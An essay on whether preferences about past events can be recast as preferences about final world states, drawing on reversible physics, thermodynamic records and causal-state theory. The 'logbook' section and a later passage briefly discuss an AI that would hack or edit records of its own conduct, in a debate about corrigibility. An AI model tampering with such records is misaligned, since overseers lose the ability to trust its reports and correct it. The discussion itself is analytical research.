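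### The collapse argument

Suppose time passes in steps, and a law φ gives exactly one next microstate for each microstate x, so that xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ). Suppose also that no two microstates lead to the same next one. The law then has an inverse, φ⁻¹, which gives the previous microstate. Someone who knew the final microstate x_T could apply the inverse once to find the one before it, twice to find the one before that, and so on back to the start. For any utility function U over histories, we can therefore define a utility function over final microstates:

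u(x_T) = U(φ⁻ᵀ(x_T), …, φ⁻²(x_T), φ⁻¹(x_T), x_T)

Here φ⁻² means applying the inverse twice, and φ⁻ᵀ means applying it T times. The two functions give the same value for each possible history, so they also give the same expected utility, whatever the histories' probabilities.

Here the modeler gets a similar result to the full-history construction without adding the past to the state. In the two-door example, the final microstate includes the mud on the doormat, the motion of the air and the agent's brain. With unlimited computing power, someone could work backward from these to the door the agent used. The function u assigns 1 to microstates from which this calculation yields "front door, then room A" or "side door, then room B", and 0 to the others.

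The argument requires that different microstates never merge, and that the state includes everything that influences what happens next. It also requires a fixed end date, because u depends on the number of steps. The future doesn't have to be determined. If each microstate had several possible successors but only one possible predecessor, the final microstate would still determine the past. The full-history model works like this, but it needs new states at every step. With a fixed set of n states, no state can have more than one successor. Each state has at least one successor and at most one predecessor, so the number of possible transitions is at least n and at most n. It is therefore exactly n, which leaves one successor for each state.

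Since φ also determines the future, the first microstate determines the whole history, and every utility over histories equals some utility over first microstates. We would not conclude from this that a man who wants to repay Maria really cares about the condition of the universe before he was born. So being able to calculate a preference from a microstate is weak evidence that the preference is about that microstate.

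### Two automata

Cellular automata make it possible to check the argument on a small scale. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of them 0 or 1, which all change at once according to a fixed rule. Edward Fredkin invented a kind called second-order, in which the next configuration c depends on the last two:

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ) ⊕ cₜ₋₁

The function f can be any rule that computes a new value for each cell from the cells around it. The symbol ⊕ compares two configurations cell by cell and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Making the same comparison twice cancels it, so the automaton can run backward:

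cₜ₋₁ = f(cₜ) ⊕ cₜ₊₁

On a ring of five cells, let f give a cell the value 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. If the first two configurations are 00000 and 00100, the next two are 01010 and 10101. Applying the backward rule to the last two recovers 00100 and then 00000.

A single configuration doesn't determine the ring's past, because any of the 32 possible configurations could have come just before 10101. The state has to be the pair of the last two configurations, just as Bertsekas had to store the previous value in a system with a time lag. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and each is the end of exactly one history of a given length. So a preference about how the ring began is always a preference about the final pair, but usually not about the final configuration alone.

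The state in Conway's Game of Life is only the current grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. A grid with a single live cell becomes empty after one step, and an empty grid stays empty. An agent that wanted there to have been a live cell at the start could not express this as a utility over final grids, because both histories end in the empty grid. Using the rule of Life as f in Fredkin's formula gives an automaton that behaves quite differently from Life but is reversible, because its state also includes the previous grid.

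### When the actions come from outside

Reversible actions aren't enough to preserve the past. Suppose the state is a single bit, which an agent can leave alone ("stay") or change ("flip"). Each action is reversible, since a second flip undoes the first and staying changes nothing. If the bit starts at 0 and the agent acts ten times, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of actions but only two final states, and 512 sequences lead to each. An agent that wants its first action to be a flip can't express this as a utility over the final bit. To run the process backward, we would need to know which action to undo at each step, and the bit doesn't contain that information.

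The problem affects any model with finitely many states in which the agent chooses freely among two or more actions. With n states, k actions and T steps, there are n × kᵀ combinations of a starting state and a sequence of actions, but at most n final states.

The count changes if the agent is part of the state. Let the agent be a tape of ten cells, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "stay". The bit responds to the first cell at the first step, the second cell at the second step, and so on. There are now 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 starting states and the same number of final states, and each final state has exactly one past. If the tape is 1000000000 and the bit ends at 1, then the bit started at 0, and the agent flipped it at the first step and left it alone afterward. This works only if the agent keeps the tape. Clearing it would turn 1,024 different tapes into one, which is impossible under a reversible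 law, so the agent can blank the tape only by moving its contents somewhere else.

The collapse argument therefore applies to a world that contains the agent, but not to an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the actions come from outside the state. If the world containing the agent is deterministic, each microstate has only one successor, so the agent never has two actions available in the same microstate. Wentworth's theorem about final states compares what an agent does in a state with what it could have done there instead, which requires a coarser description than the microstate.

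### Whether velocity belongs to the present

Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard formulation of classical physics, appears to meet the conditions of the argument. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) gives the state of a system in this theory as a pair (q, p), where q is the particles' positions and p is their momenta, usually mass times velocity. If a particle with no forces on it is now at 10 meters and moving at 2 meters per second, it was at 4 meters three seconds ago. When forces act on the particles, a physicist can divide the time into ever shorter intervals and update the positions and velocities in each, working either forward or backward in time.

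A particle at 10 meters could have come from anywhere if we don't know its velocity. In *Time and Chance*, Albert (2000) argues that velocity isn't part of the state at an instant. He requires that the states at different times be logically independent of one another, and that the states at all times together contain every physical fact. A list of positions meets both conditions. Including velocity would violate the first, because velocity is the rate at which position changes, so the positions just before and after an instant already determine it. On his view, Newton's laws connect the past and future to what happens during an interval, however short, and not to the state at a single instant.

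Albert also gives a short proof that states in his sense can't generally determine what comes next. Suppose the state can go from A to B to C, with A different from C, and that whatever can happen can also happen backward. Then the state can also go from C to B to A, so either A or C can follow B. Either one can also come before B, so B doesn't determine the past either. For example, the ring of five cells can go from 00100 through 01010 to 10101, or the other way.

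Other philosophers disagree with Albert about velocity. *Against Pointillisme about Mechanics* describes a reply by the philosopher Smith, who points out that a particle's velocity at one instant is compatible with any position and velocity at any other single instant. Smith also sees no good reason to depart from the physicists' usage. *On the Time Reversal Invariance of Classical Electromagnetic Theory* rejects Albert's criticism too. In *Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?*, Arntzenius (2000) finds serious drawbacks in three positions: that motion is only being in different places at different times, that velocity is a separate property that helps cause later positions, and that instants don't exist.

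*Against Pointillisme about Mechanics* concludes that velocity depends on other times, but only on those in an arbitrarily short interval around the present. Whether to call velocity part of the "instantaneous state" is then a question of wording, and the paper recommends following physicists, who include it because under their laws positions alone don't determine what happens later.

The question is harder to dismiss as verbal if we want the state to be objective. Struyve (2023), in *Time reversal invariance and ontology*, shows that the same motions fit more than one account of what exists. Momentum can be just a name for mass times velocity. Alternatively, each particle might carry a separate arrow P, and a law of nature might keep P equal to mass times velocity:

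m dX/dt = P,  dP/dt = −∇V(X)

Here X is the particle's position and the second equation gives the force on it. If P exists in its own right, it belongs to the state even by Albert's standards, and the state determines the past. If P is only a name, Albert's state contains positions but not P, and it does not determine the past. No observation of how the particles move could decide between these two accounts of P.

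Struyve describes the standard notion of a state as one that includes extra variables so that the state and the laws together fix a unique solution. On that definition, the present determines the past in a deterministic theory such as Newton's because physicists have added variables to the state until it does. But Newtonian mechanics needs only a velocity for each particle, with no information about earlier times, and it is a fact about the laws that this small addition is enough.

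### Two meanings of "reversible"

Physicists call a law reversible if a film of any process it allows, played backward, also shows a process it allows. The collapse argument needs a different property, that the final state has only one possible past. Albert describes imaginary laws that have one of these properties without the other.

| Law | Can every process also happen backward? | Does the final state determine the past? |
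|---|---|---|
| Newton's laws, with velocities in the state | Yes | Yes |
| Particles always move toward a fixed blue dot, faster the farther away they are | No | Yes |
| Newton's laws, except that at noon on one day every particle jumps to the nearest blue dot | No | No |
| A particle has an even chance of switching between two boxes each second | Yes | No |

Under the second law, a particle's speed in feet per second equals its distance from the dot in feet. Particles never move away from the dot, so the film played backward would violate the law, but a particle that is now one foot away must have been about 2.7 feet away a second ago. Under the third law, two particles that had the same velocity at different distances from the dot are in the same condition after noon, so nobody could work out where they came from.

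Under the last law, particles move by chance, and every sequence of boxes is as likely as its reverse, given where each begins. But the law alone doesn't determine the probability that a particle now in box 1 was in box 2 a second ago, because that also depends on where the particles started. If 100 particles start in box 1, about 50 will still be there a second later, and all of those will have come from box 1. If 50 start in each box, about half of those in box 1 a second later will have come from box 2. The final state would determine the past only if it included a record of where each particle had been.

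### Quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, the state is a wave function ψ, and the Schrödinger equation determines how it changes from its present value alone. There is no dispute about velocity here, because Struyve finds that Albert's notion of a state and the standard one coincide. The wave function of a closed system evolves in a way called unitary, which never makes two different wave functions the same. If V stands for the evolution from the start to time T, then

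ψ(T) = Vψ(0) and ψ(0) = V⁻¹ψ(T)

The collapse argument needs this condition. But *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (Walleghem, 2026) explains that textbooks also describe a second kind of change, in which a system in a combination of several states jumps at random to one of them when someone measures it. Suppose one particle is definitely in state 0, and another is in an equal combination of 0 and 1. If a measurement gives 0 for both, both are then in state 0, and you can't tell from the particles that they started out differently. Walleghem calls it an open problem what counts as a measurement and when the second kind of change should replace the first.

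Some interpretations of quantum mechanics have no such jumps. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in some branch of the wave function, which always evolves unitarily. The final wave function therefore determines all the earlier ones, but each includes every branch. If a person cares only about what happened in her own branch, we also need to know which branch is hers. Pilot-wave theory adds definite particle positions, guided by the wave function, and the two together determine the past. In collapse theories, the jumps are real, random physical events, so different pasts can lead to the same state.

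Physicists don't agree on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an online questionnaire from the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*. Of the respondents, 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which the questionnaire defined as including collapse on measurement, and another 6.5% chose collapse theories. Many worlds had 11.0% and pilot-wave theory 5.8%. Anyone could respond, so these figures are not estimates for physicists in general, but they don't suggest a consensus that the wave function always evolves reversibly.

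### Black holes

Black holes might destroy information about the past even if measurement does not. Stephen Hawking argued in the 1970s that a black hole slowly gives off radiation and eventually disappears. By his calculation, the radiation doesn't depend on the details of what fell in. If someone threw in either a diary or a blank notebook of the same mass, and no other trace of the difference remained, the universe would end up in the same state either way. A preference that the diary had been written could then not be a preference about the final state.

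Unitary evolution rules this out, so one of the two must be wrong. Physicists study the conflict through the entropy of the radiation, which measures how strongly the radiation is linked to whatever remains in the black hole. In Hawking's calculation, the entropy keeps rising until the black hole has gone. If the evolution is unitary, the entropy should rise and then fall, following the Page curve. The island formula, a newer method of calculation, gives the Page curve instead of Hawking's result, according to *An algebraic description of the Page transition* (2026).

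This is considerable evidence that information survives, but it hasn't settled the question. *Entanglement island and Page curve for one-sided rotating Kerr black holes* (2026) still describes the paradox as one of the field's longstanding challenges, and the recovery of the Page curve within the AdS/CFT correspondence as a major development. That correspondence equates a theory of gravity in one kind of curved spacetime with a quantum theory on its boundary, and our expanding universe doesn't appear to be that kind.

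In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 54.2% of respondents thought that information survives (30.5% that it comes out in the radiation and 23.7% that it stays in a remnant of the black hole), while 18.8% thought it is lost for good. The earlier *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), conducted at a specialist conference, found 53% for survival and 22% for loss. According to the conference survey's report, both loss and remnants conflict with the holographic principle, on which the boundary of a region encodes everything inside it. Some experts think this principle settles the matter, but 42.5% of respondents in the larger survey chose one of those two answers.

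### Why a room is not enough

If the laws are perfectly reversible, the collapse argument applies to the universe as a whole, but not to the parts of it that people usually care about. When the two-door agent walks in by the front door, light bounces off it, and some of that light leaves through a window and is 300,000 kilometers away one second later.

A model with two bits shows how a room can lose its past under a reversible law. Let one bit be in the room, and let a pulse of light carry the other. The pulse arrives with the value 0, exchanges values with the room and leaves:

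(room r, light 0) → (room 0, light r)

Applying the exchange again would restore the original values, so no information is lost overall. But the room now contains 0 whatever r was, so a utility over its final state can't depend on r, although a utility over the room and the light together can.

Steane (2025), in *The Extended Wigner's Friend, Many-and Single-Worlds and Reasoning from Observation*, doubts that physicists can treat a system as isolated when anything like a measurement happens in it. An agent that looks around and acts on what it sees is constantly carrying out such processes, so the doubt applies to a sealed room with an agent inside. If the room can't be isolated, the final state would have to include everything that light from the room could reach, which in the long run means the state of the universe. In relativity there is also no unique present moment across the universe,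 although under reversible laws any complete slice through spacetime could serve as the final state.

### What follows if the argument works

Ngo considered this argument in a footnote to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The essay's example is a writer who wants her book to be so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. Ngo says that no state of the world at a single time contains enough information to determine whether she succeeded, because evidence of earlier readers may have disappeared. In the footnote, Ngo grants that the present state of the universe does in theory contain this information if quantum mechanics is unitary.

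Ngo restricts his claim to large-scale phenomena because he doesn't think our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics. His second reason is that if the objection is correct, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for trajectories, but that he stood by the broad argument.

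The second reason is a serious difficulty for treating the microstate as the privileged state. If the final microstate determines the whole history, it also determines how many points an agent earns under Shah's recipe, so every policy is optimal for some utility over final microstates. Restricting preferences to final states would then rule out no policy. Byrnes grants that the two kinds of preference are formally equivalent but dismisses this as a technicality, because the utility over microstates would be unimaginably complicated. Without a limit on complexity, the constantly twitching robot's preferences count as state-based along with the two-door agent's.

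## What survives in records and coarse descriptions

People and robots never know the microstate of the world, so they use macrostates. These are coarse descriptions, such as "the doormat is muddy" or "the glass contains water", that each fit an enormous number of microstates. If we count a preference as state-based only if it depends on the final macrostate, the twitching robot's preference no longer qualifies automatically, because most twitches leave no visible trace. Whether a preference about the past qualifies depends on which events leave records, present features of the world from which someone can infer what happened.

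### How different pasts merge

Macrostates can merge even if microstates never do. Suppose a glass has three possible macrostates: ice on the left (10 microstates), ice on the right (10 microstates) and only water (1,000 microstates). Suppose also that the ice melts in a single step. If the law is reversible, the 20 microstates with ice lead to 20 different microstates of water. Someone who knew the exact microstate of the water could work out which side the ice had been on, but someone who knew only the macrostate couldn't.

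*Probability as a physical motive* gives the general reason. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates it covers, and by the second law of thermodynamics, macrostates tend to lead to larger ones. Under reversible laws, however, a set of microstates stays the same size as it evolves, so a large macrostate can contain the microstates that evolve from several smaller ones. The paper concludes that without a record of the past, predicting a later macrostate is easier than inferring an earlier one.

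In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* (1997), the physicist James Hartle explains that at large scales, friction and chaos usually make calculations of the past unstable. The solar system is an exception, since astronomers can calculate the planets' past positions from their current positions and velocities. A ball that has rolled to a stop could have started almost anywhere, so its past can't be calculated in the same way.

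### Why some events leave records

The same glass shows why reliable records are surprising. Only 20 of the 1,000 microstates of water came from ice. If we treat all 1,000 as equally likely, the chance that the glass contained ice a moment ago is 2%. The chance that ice will form in the next moment is also 2%, because the law is reversible and 20 microstates of water must lead to the 20 with ice. With realistic numbers, this reasoning works very well for predicting the future but fails badly when used to infer the past. It implies that a half-melted ice cube probably formed by chance from water. As *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) points out, it also implies that our memories and records are probably wrong.

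Albert's solution is to assume that the universe began in a particular low-entropy macrostate, which is called the Past Hypothesis. The half-melted cube then probably came from a larger cube. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that, under this assumption, most things that look like records, such as the craters on the moon, will be reliable. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, Albert thinks we have to assume the hypothesis to know anything about the past, while other philosophers treat it as an ordinary fact about the universe.

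*Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) argues that we may not need the Past Hypothesis to trust records. We can ask which past would have made the present most likely, instead of which past is most likely given the present. If we find a half-melted ice cube at room temperature, we should infer that it used to be larger, because a larger cube would almost certainly shrink into a half-melted one, while water would almost never freeze into one.

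These arguments leave open what makes something a record. *How to explain the direction of time* (Fernandes, 2022) compares two answers. For the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, a record is a condition that a partly isolated system would hardly ever reach on its own, but would probably reach after a certain contact with its surroundings. Doormats don't become muddy by themselves, so mud on the mat is a record of someone's shoes. Critics objected that soup cans scattered across a supermarket floor are a record of a collision, although scattered cans are more disordered than stacked ones. Fernandes replies that the relevant system is the whole supermarket, including the staff who restack the shelves, and that scattered cans are improbable for that system.

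Albert instead compares records to measurements, which require knowledge of two times. If the doormat was clean at nine and is muddy at ten, someone stepped on it in between. If we don't know that the mat was clean, we can infer it from something we know about an earlier time, and the Past Hypothesis provides the earliest starting point. Fernandes objects that Albert doesn't explain how we know the Past Hypothesis, and doesn't use the fact that the initial entropy was low.

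*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) also questions whether current proposals explain why we have more reliable records of the past than of the future. It suggests that attractors, conditions toward which many histories converge, could be part of the explanation. Some information about the past can survive this convergence. For example, if a ball rolls into one of two valleys separated by a ridge, its final position shows which side of the ridge it started on, though not exactly where.

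Nothing guarantees a record of any particular event. According to Fernandes, Albert accepts that even some large events may have left no trace today. Hartle gives the example of Aristotle's lost work on comedy and points out that surviving texts may contain mistakes or be forgeries.

### The book and the song

Ngo's example of a writer who wants someone to read her book every year for a thousand years depends on this kind of loss. Suppose nobody reads it in year 412. A thousand years from now, the libraries may look the same as if one person had read it that year and told no one. Adding one yes-or-no fact to the state, whether a year has passed without a reader, would make her preference Markov, but nothing in the world necessarily records that fact. Ngo adds that someone could also have falsified the records.

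In another example, which Shah suggested to Ngo, a musician wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Her preference would not be satisfied if she played only the last note and falsely remembered playing the rest. A macrostate that includes her memory doesn't determine whether she succeeded, because that record can be wrong and there may be no recording to correct it.

Byrnes defines the distinction differently. In a later comment under his essay *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021), he says that a preference can be purely about future states even if it concerns several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, as long as events during the course of action play little part in the decision. By this definition, if the writer finishes her book this year and then leaves it alone, her preference is about future states, even if no single later macrostate shows whether she succeeded.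 The same goal no longer qualifies if a publisher has to promote the book throughout the thousand years.

### The logbook

The essay is about AIs that let people switch them off or change their goals. Byrnes doubts that an AI with preferences only about future states would do this, and proposes that it also care about whether humans remain in control throughout.

A commenter objected that states contain records. If someone writes down every event in a logbook as it happens, a preference about the course of events could take the form of a preference about what the logbook contains far in the future. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if the logbook is accurate, but argued that the world is full of records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently.

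Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the AI can hack the logbook, it will, like any agent that does whatever leads to the future it wants. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, Byrnes thinks it no longer makes sense to describe the AI as having preferences about a future state. The AI has preferences over histories, and the logbook is just part of how its designers gave it those preferences.

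The first case is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace the past with a record of it. The second is less clearly a problem. If the logbook is perfect, an AI that cares about the entries will behave the same as one that cares about the events, so we can't tell from an AI's behavior which it cares about. The two AIs differ only in what they would do if the logbook had a flaw.

Most real records fall between these extremes. Suppose an event leaves 20 traces, and a forger has a 90% chance of altering each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of altering all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 traces it is about 0.5%. This supports the commenter's point, but only for an AI whose preference depends on all the traces. If the AI cares only about the logbook, one successful forgery is enough.

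### Wanting a fact and wanting a record of it

Suppose one agent wants to have come in by the front door, and another wants there to be mud on the front doormat. The first preference is about a past event, and the second is about something that would normally be a record of that event.

| What the agent does | Agent that wants the fact | Agent that wants the record |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the front door and leaves mud on the mat | Satisfied | Satisfied |
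| Uses the front door and cleans the mat | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Uses the side door and puts mud on the front mat | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Uses the side door and leaves the front mat clean | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

If using the front door is the easiest way to get mud on the mat, both agents will use it. If the front door is a ten-minute walk away and there is a bucket of mud nearby, only the first agent has a reason to walk there.

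The two agents also behave differently once inside. The first can't change which door it used, but it may still protect the mud as evidence, for example if it might forget which door it used and the right room depends on that. The second agent will protect the mud for its own sake, and if a cleaner removes it, the agent will want to put it back.

An agent that cares about the facts often wants accurate records, even when the news is bad. A writer who wants readers can use an accurate count of them to decide whether to advertise. If she only wants a library register full of names, she can write the names herself. Byrnes similarly argues that a woman who wants to save the rainforest would turn down a machine that made her believe she had saved it.

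A utility over final macrostates can express the preference for mud. It can express the preference for having used the front door only if every possible history leaves a macrostate that shows which door the agent used. If some histories leave misleading evidence or none, replacing the preference for having used the front door with a preference for a record of it changes what the agent wants.

### The cost of reading the past from a microstate

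Someone could still avoid relying on records by going back to describing the state as a microstate, a move Byrnes dismissed as a technicality. In his example, an AI prefers to tell the truth right now. The equivalent preference about a later microstate would be an "unfathomably complicated" preference about the positions of atoms.

Using such a preference could require extremely precise measurements. Suppose a physicist uses classical mechanics to calculate backward from the present, and any error in her measurements doubles with each second she goes back. After 100 seconds, the error is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, times as large. To compensate, she needs about 100 extra bits (binary digits) of precision for each coordinate. To work out where a particle was 100 seconds ago to within a millimeter, she would have to know its present position to within 8 × 10⁻³⁴ meters, which is less than a billionth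 of a billionth of the width of a proton.

Writing down 100 extra bits is easy, and an event an hour ago would need only 3,600. The hard part is measuring that precisely for every particle that could affect the answer. Quantum mechanics also doesn't allow a particle's position and momentum both to be this exact. For air, a doubling time of one second is far too long, because each molecule collides with others billions of times a second and each collision magnifies the error.

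Light will also have carried away some of the necessary information, as it did from the two-door building. Hartle describes a grain of dust in deep space that scatters about 100 billion photons every second, which no one can catch without having prepared beforehand. Hartle adds that in quantum mechanics, calculating the probabilities of past events generally requires a theory of the universe's initial state as well as present data.

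Byrnes is therefore right that the microscopic version is useless in practice, even though it can be defined by a short rule: "calculate the past from the final microstate and check whether the AI told the truth". But the AI doesn't need this calculation, because it can check whether a statement is true, as far as it knows, when it decides what to say.

If someone records the conversation, the preference also has a simple macroscopic version, in which the AI wants the recording to contain a true statement. This version is much easier to check, but it gives the AI a reason to edit the recording.

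### Who decides what belongs in the macrostate?

Records have one clear advantage over memory that a modeler adds to the state, which is that the modeler doesn't choose what they preserve. In the building with ten doors, suppose that utility can depend only on the evening's macrostate, in which the mud shows only whether the agent came in on the north or the south side. Four of the 1,024 policies can be optimal, as before, but now the mud determines this number.

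However, the number of policies that can be optimal depends on the available evidence. Only two can be optimal after a cleaner washes the floors, but all 1,024 can be if a forensic laboratory can identify the exact door from carpet fibers. The agent's preference is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as state-based depends on whether the floors have been washed and what the laboratory can detect.

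We could let the agent's senses determine the macrostate. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, argues that our macroscopic variables depend on how we physically interact with the rest of the world. He suggests that the low entropy of the past may be due to this interaction and not to an unusual early microstate. On this view, agents can't simply choose their macrostates, because a person can't decide to smell what a dog smells. But a dog and its owner would have different macrostates. If the dog can smell which door a visitor used and the owner can't, the same preference about the door could be about states for the dog and about histories for the owner.

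Hartle offers a less personal standard. The variables of classical physics include averages of energy, momentum and chemical composition over small volumes of space. He considers their fairly predictable patterns a feature of the universe, not a human choice. He leaves open whether very different variables could be just as predictable. Even if none are, observers can still choose how large a volume to average over. Averages over a cubic meter would leave out the writing in a logbook, while averages over cubes a tenth of a millimeter wide would include it.

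How much time a state covers is also a choice. The commenter who proposed the logbook gave the example of a school day. For someone planning the timetable, each lesson can be a state, and a preference for evenly spaced breaks is about the trajectory. For a student thinking about the content of the history lesson, the whole Iron Age might be a single state. The commenter suggested talking about preferences over "outcomes" instead, and accepting that it takes judgment to decide what counts as one. Byrnes found this confusing and replied that an AI could rank states of the world at a fixed time, such as midnight on January 1, 2050. Fixing the time still leaves open how much detail a state includes.

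## State as whatever predicts the future

A state can be defined to include whatever details help predict what happens next. A fact about the past then belongs to the present state if it affects what could happen from now on, and a preference is history-based if it depends on past facts that don't affect this. The test for merging histories is similar to the one for preference memory, but it compares predictions instead of preferences, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

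### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989 for processes that someone watches without influencing them. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put it on a rigorous footing. They treat two histories h and h′ as equivalent if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

and call each class of equivalent histories a causal state. Physicists still use this definition, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies it to chains of magnetic spins.

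One example is a process that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 1, and always produces 1 after a 0. Only the latest symbol affects the predictions, however long the history is, so there are two causal states, "just had a 1" and "just had a 0". Suppose the process spends a share p of its time in "just had a 1". It can enter "just had a 0" only from that state, and does so with probability ½, so 1 − p = p/2. The weights are therefore ⅔ for "just had a 1" and ⅓ for "just had a 0".

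Shalizi and Crutchfield measure how much a process remembers by the average number of bits needed to specify its causal state:

−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ ≈ 0.92 bits

The answer is slightly less than one bit because one state is more common than the other.

### Why no other summary does better

By definition, a causal state gives the same predictions as the complete history, so it is sufficient for prediction. An observer can also keep it up to date without looking back. For any next symbol s and any later future f,

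P(f | h, then s) = P(s, then f | h) / P(s | h)

If h and h′ belong to the same causal state, the right-hand side is the same for both. They therefore still share a causal state after the next symbol, which makes the sequence of causal states Markov.

To show that causal states are also minimal, suppose another summary R predicts as well as the complete history. If one value of R covered histories from two causal states, its prediction would average two different distributions, which increases uncertainty. In the example, an observer who merged the two states would know only that a third of all symbols are 0s, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. An observer who knows the causal state has one bit of uncertainty two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.67 bits. So R can't mix histories from different causal states, except for histories with zero probability.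 The value of R therefore determines the causal state, so R takes at least as many bits to store as the causal state does.

Uniqueness follows from the same comparison. The bits in R are those in the causal state plus any that R adds. If R has no more bits than the causal state, it adds none, so the causal state also determines R. The two summaries then differ only in how they label the classes.

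Shalizi and Crutchfield note that without minimality, anyone could make a process's internal states more elaborate without changing its output, so its measured complexity would be arbitrary. A modeler augments the state in this way when she adds the door to the state of a building in which the door affects nothing. Causal states exclude such additions. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the model built from causal states as a system's unique optimal predictor of minimal size.

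### Predictions for an agent that acts

An agent's actions affect its surroundings, so a prediction has to specify those actions. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) base their theory on tests, which are sequences of actions and observations, such as "try room A, and it opens". The prediction for a test after a given history is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. They arrange the predictions in an infinite table with a row for each history and a column for each test. Two histories have the same predictive state if their rows are identical.

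In the version of the two-door building where room A opens only to visitors who signed in at the front desk, the test "try room A, and it opens" has a prediction of 1 if the agent entered by the front door and 0 if it entered by the side door, so the hall contains two predictive states. In the original building, both rooms open to everyone. If nothing the agent could later observe shows which door it used, every test has the same prediction for both doors, and the hall contains only one predictive state.

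Singh and colleagues regard the table as the system itself and not as a model of it, because it lists what would happen in every possible experiment. A few columns, the core tests, are often enough to work out the rest. For the process in which 0 never follows 0, the table begins like this:

| Latest symbol | "0" | "1" | "0, then 1" | "1, then 0" | "1, then 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
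| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The predictions for "0" and "1" determine the others. For example, "1, then 0" is always half as likely as "1". A system can have infinitely many different rows but need only finitely many core tests. Singh and colleagues cite a system that needs only three, even though no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce it. How much memory a system has therefore depends on whether we count its predictive states or the numbers needed to specify one.

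### The first toss of a coin

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once a minute and never stops. An agent watches, and after the tenth toss it names a face, which it wants to match the first toss. The machine keeps no record, and nobody tells the agent whether it was right.

The tosses are independent, so after any history each sequence of n future tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, whatever the agent says. This means there is only one predictive state. But the preference needs two memory classes, because naming heads is worth 1 if the first toss was heads and 0 if it was tails. The preference is therefore history-based under a definition of state that doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

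But this version of the standard leaves out too much. The latest toss doesn't help to predict the next one either, so an agent that wanted the tenth toss to be heads would have a history-based preference as soon as the coin landed. The state can likewise leave out any feature of the present that has no lasting effects. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* gives the example of measuring the pressure and energy of a liter of gas once a year. Each reading is useless for predicting the next, so the causal state includes neither variable. If a process has a last step, nothing remains to predict after it, so all histories end in the same state.

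A simple repair is to define the state as the present observation together with the predictive state. The state then includes the latest toss but not the first. The repaired standard classifies some of the earlier examples as follows.

| Preference | What could reveal the past event later | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a room according to the door used | Nothing | History-based |
| The same, if mud always marks the door used | A look at the doormats | State-based |
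| Serve coffee only if someone is waiting for it | The person is likely to ask again | State-based |
| Refuse risky bets after reaching $100 | A look in the wallet | State-based |
| Name the first toss | Nothing | History-based |

The repaired standard also restores some predictions about behavior. In the building with ten doors, if nothing shows which door the agent used, a utility over final states can again make only "always A" or "always B" optimal, unless the agent is indifferent between the rooms. A log of the agent's actions, like the one Ofer and Turner discussed, makes no difference if nobody can ever read it. But if the agent can read the log, different entries lead to different predictions, so the paths still end in different states.

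### States that also predict rewards

Engineers usually want a state that helps an agent choose actions. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a predictive state may not be enough for this. In the paper's example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for picking up a load at one end if it isn't already carrying one, and another for dropping the load at the other end. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything.

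The robot can be in any of five positions, with or without a load, so it has ten possible conditions. Nothing it will see depends on the load, so predictions about its observations reveal only its position. Suppose each successful pickup or delivery earns a reward of 1. The closest approximation to this reward that ignores the load gives the robot ½ at either end, whether or not it has anything to pick up or deliver. Under that approximation, the robot could earn ½ at every step by pushing against the wall at the loading end. Baisero and Amato found that many standard test problems contain rewards that predictive states can't represent accurately.

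The example also shows a weakness in using the standard to classify preferences. Whether the robot is carrying a load is a fact about the present, but a preference about it counts as history-based because the robot has no load sensor. The same preference would be state-based if the robot had one.

Adding observations can also turn a preference about states into one about histories. Suppose an agent wants to carry an umbrella exactly when the morning forecast was for rain. If it can't see the sky, the forecast helps it predict whether it will get wet, so the forecast belongs to the predictive state. Once it can see the sky, the forecast may no longer improve that prediction. The forecast then drops out of the predictive state, and the preference becomes history-based.

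Some earlier methods avoided the problem with rewards by letting the agent observe them. The robot could then tell from its last reward whether it was loaded. Baisero and Amato object that this changes the task, since it gives the agent clues it wouldn't otherwise have. Their own method makes the state predict rewards without showing them to the agent.

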